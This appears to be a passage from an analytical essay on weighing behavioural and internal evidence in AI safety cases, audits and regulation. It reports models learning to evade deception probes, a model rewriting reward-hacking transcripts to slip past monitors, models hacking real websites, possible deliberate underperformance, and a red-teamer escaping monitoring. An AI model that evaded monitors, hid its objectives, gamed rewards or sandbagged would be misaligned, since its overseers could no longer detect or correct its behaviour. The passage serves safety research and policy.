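There is good reason to expect the two kinds of evidence to miss some of the same problems. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that several person-weeks of interpretability work would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but did not think it would catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts its researchers studied. Behavioral tests have the same limitation. If 20 percent of hidden objectives stay inactive in every situation that anyone tests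 or inspects, adding more methods of this kind cannot bring the probability of a hidden objective below about 1 percent, even if they catch all the others.

An assessor should ask what input each method uses. A second set of invented scenarios adds less than searching the training data or monitoring real use, either of which might reveal an objective that none of the scenarios would.

### Training against a signal

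A developer who penalizes a model whenever a deception probe gives a high reading may make it less deceptive or may only teach it to evade the probe, because either change lowers the reading and so avoids the penalty.

Suppose that this training removes the hidden objective from 250 of the 500 models that have one, and teaches the other 250 to evade the audit. All 10,000 models now get a clean result, and 2.5 percent of them have a hidden objective. The training has halved the risk, but the audit no longer shows which models are dangerous. An assessor who knew that the risk had halved, but still believed that the audit caught 80 percent of hidden objectives, would calculate a probability of about 0.5 percent, roughly a fifth of the true figure.

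Anthropic ran a related experiment on the monitors that check transcripts for reward hacking during training. Researchers gave Mythos Preview transcripts in which the monitors reliably detected a hack and asked it to rewrite them so that the hack was less noticeable. With one attempt, the model never got a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. When it had up to ten rounds, with five versions in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40 percent of the hacks below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically difficult because it does not train models against these monitors. The experiment used text rather than activations, but it shows how quickly feedback can weaken a monitor, and training could provide far more than ten rounds.

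A signal keeps its value as evidence if it is not used in training, because training has then not rewarded the model for changing the reading without changing what it measures. Anthropic says it treats its audits and monitors as a final test. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, researchers build a simple separate evaluation that reproduces it, then write training data that differs from both that evaluation and the original test.

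Repeated attempts can weaken even a held-out audit. Suppose a developer adjusts the training whenever the audit finds something, but each adjustment leaves the hidden objective in place and gives it a new 20 percent chance of escaping detection. The model would pass within five attempts 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so a clean result would lower the assessor's probability of a hidden objective only from 5 to 3.4 percent. Anthropic tries to avoid this by finding the cause of a subtle problem before changing the training. It has deliberately left some problems alone, such as unwanted whistleblowing, because it has not found their causes.

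Signals can also leak into training by accident. Anthropic stated in the February report that it did not train models in ways that directly rewarded their reasoning for looking a particular way. In April, the company disclosed that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, the subject of the February report. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes another, smaller leak in the training of Opus 4.6. The finished model may give no sign of a leak, so an assessor needs records of what the training code had access to.

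### What published safety arguments rest on

*Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) was an early template for arguing that a model will not cause a catastrophe by covertly pursuing its own goals. A developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, that its scheming could not do serious harm, or that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it tried to cause it. Evidence that the model shares its developers' aims could further support the case. Google DeepMind used the first argument in its scheming inability case.

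*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not negligible. Later that year, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explained that the usual division into capability, alignment and control had not suited current models. Without monitoring, these models could already do many alarming things, so arguing that they were incapable of harm was no longer enough.

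The February 2026 report combined three claims, which correspond closely to the numbers in the illustration. The first is that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, which sets the starting probability. The second is that the company's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The third is that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden them, which means the detection rate is high. Anthropic did not consider any of these claims sufficient alone. It gave interpretability a supporting role because it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to draw a definitive conclusion from them. It compared this limitation to that of neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people.

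The April report on Mythos Preview dealt with evaluation awareness mainly by relying on monitored use inside Anthropic, where the model was doing real work rather than being tested. Steering provided some evidence about situations too extreme to arise in ordinary work. But Anthropic had no direct evidence that steering would reveal a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real, and it did not use steering in its most realistic audits.

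The claim that a model can't hide its goals is the hardest to support, because the evidence comes largely from behavioral tests of secrecy. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it wrote a long chain of thought, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. A model that wanted to seem bad at keeping secrets could fail this test on purpose. Anthropic thinks that is unlikely, partly because the changes in scores from one model to the next have been plausible, but can't rule it out. Internal evidence could be especially useful here. The AI Security Institute tried using probes to detect deliberate underperformance, a similar problem, but the probes made many errors.

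Anthropic's April report also separates the probability that a model attempts serious harm from the probability that an attempt succeeds. In the illustration, raising the audit's detection rate from 30 to 80 percent cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 3.4. Safeguards that stop nine out of ten attempts would cut it by a factor of ten, even if no one learned the model's goals. But safeguards can also miss attacks. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, and the best strategy escaped detection almost every time.

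According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Under this definition, full understanding may require interpretability tools that do not exist yet. Anthropic therefore has to rely mostly on behavioral evidence to argue about a property of the model's internal computations.

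The report's eight main claims are not independent. Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if its models had strong abilities to act covertly. Mowshowitz also objects to the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior, since it learned only by reviewing old test runs that its models had hacked real websites.

Anthropic attributes its higher risk rating in August to greater uncertainty after those incidents. Its audits and inspections of model internals did not prompt the change.

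### Access and legal requirements

An outside assessor who can only send prompts to a model can't check most of this evidence. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need two more kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and activations. Auditors can use it to search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the model's internals and retrain the model to see what emerges. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

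Seth and Sankarapu turn these into a scale that runs from behavioral access, through documents, to partial and full access to the model's internals. They use it to define an *audit gap*, the difference between the access that a law's safety claims presuppose and the access that independent evaluators routinely get. They examined seven laws and guidelines closely and found an audit gap for at least one claim in each. A weakness of the scale is that it ranks documents and data below internals. In experiments with planted objectives, searching the right training data was sometimes the quickest way to find the objective.

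Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents. It does not specifically require interpretability. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025, which calls for them to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Such an explanation is close to a safety case. Seth and Sankarapu judge that outside evaluators could check such claims only partly, and only if developers gave them more access.

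Another part of the Act is meant to let people who oversee high-risk systems correctly interpret those systems' outputs. Seth and Sankarapu point out that it does not specify how accurate an interpretation must be or how to verify it. A developer could arguably comply by supplying a heat map of the words a model attended to, even if the map showed little about how the model reached its answer.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It can be hard to establish whether a model was deceiving anyone, as the dispute over Mythos 5's beliefs showed. Seth and Sankarapu give SB 53 their worst rating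 because checking its claims would require access that independent evaluators do not have at scale. They contrast it with SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required third parties to make safety determinations, but which the governor vetoed.

Outsiders otherwise depend on what developers choose to provide. Anthropic says that since April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company has been able to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested one for the August report when that report was published. METR's later review relied on the published text, which had important gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that Claude, in its own review of the report, described as among the most informative about alignment.

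### The risk of false assurance

Lawmakers could close part of the gap by requiring developers to submit internal evidence. One objection is that the methods are not ready and that official approval would make weak evidence look strong. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Interpretability as Alignment* of "explanation theater", in which persuasive accounts of how a model works fail under scrutiny but still create false confidence in its safety.

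The illustration shows how this could happen. Suppose a regulator allows a model's release only if the probability of a hidden objective is below 2 percent. A developer cites an 80 percent detection rate from planted faults, calculates a probability of 1.1 percent and gets approval. If the true detection rate for natural faults is 30 percent, the probability is 3.7 percent and the regulator should have refused. Without the audit, the probability would have been 5 percent and the regulator would have refused.

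Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their own proposal for a voluntary trial. A developer would submit a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would try to reproduce all three in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome either way. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

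Seth and Sankarapu argue that agreement among three methods is harder to fake and less likely to arise by mistake. This holds to the extent that the methods fail for different reasons. If all three rely on the same unrepresentative examples, they could agree and all be wrong. A fixed passing score also gives developers a target to train toward, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge.

More fundamentally, the trial accepts only claims that an evaluator can settle with test examples, such as the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. No set of examples can settle whether a model has a hidden objective. The trial could usefully show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it would not verify the claims of absence that motivated the proposal.

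The objection is convincing against a law that names a particular method and treats a pass as proof. It is much weaker against a law that gives qualified outsiders access to a model's internals and training records, and requires developers to report how often their methods miss known faults. Seth and Sankarapu think that if the trial fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove, which is better than accepting weaker evidence for the same claims.

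### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists what each kind of evidence can currently support, provided that developers have kept the internal methods out of training.

| Claim about the model | Behavioral evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It has a certain capability | One documented success is enough | Adds little |
| Its failure rate in a stated use is below a limit | Enough if the tests resemble that use and the limit is not extremely low | May reveal that conditions have changed |
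| It lacks a certain capability | Supports the claim if testers tried hard to draw the capability out, including by further training | May reveal deliberate underperformance |
| Its test results carry over to real use | Realistic tests and monitored use give partial support | Can reveal unstated test awareness, and steering can estimate its effect |
| A certain motive caused an incident | Edited transcripts can show which changes alter the behavior | Can suggest motives, which steering can then test |
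| It has no hidden objective that is active in many contexts | Weak if the model might conceal the objective | Lowers the probability, by an amount that depends on the detection rate for natural faults |
| It has no harmful rule with a rare trigger | Almost no support | Almost no support yet for large models |
| Safeguards would stop it from causing serious harm | Skilled attacks on the safeguards give the best support | Probes can add a monitor that does not rely on the model's written reasoning |
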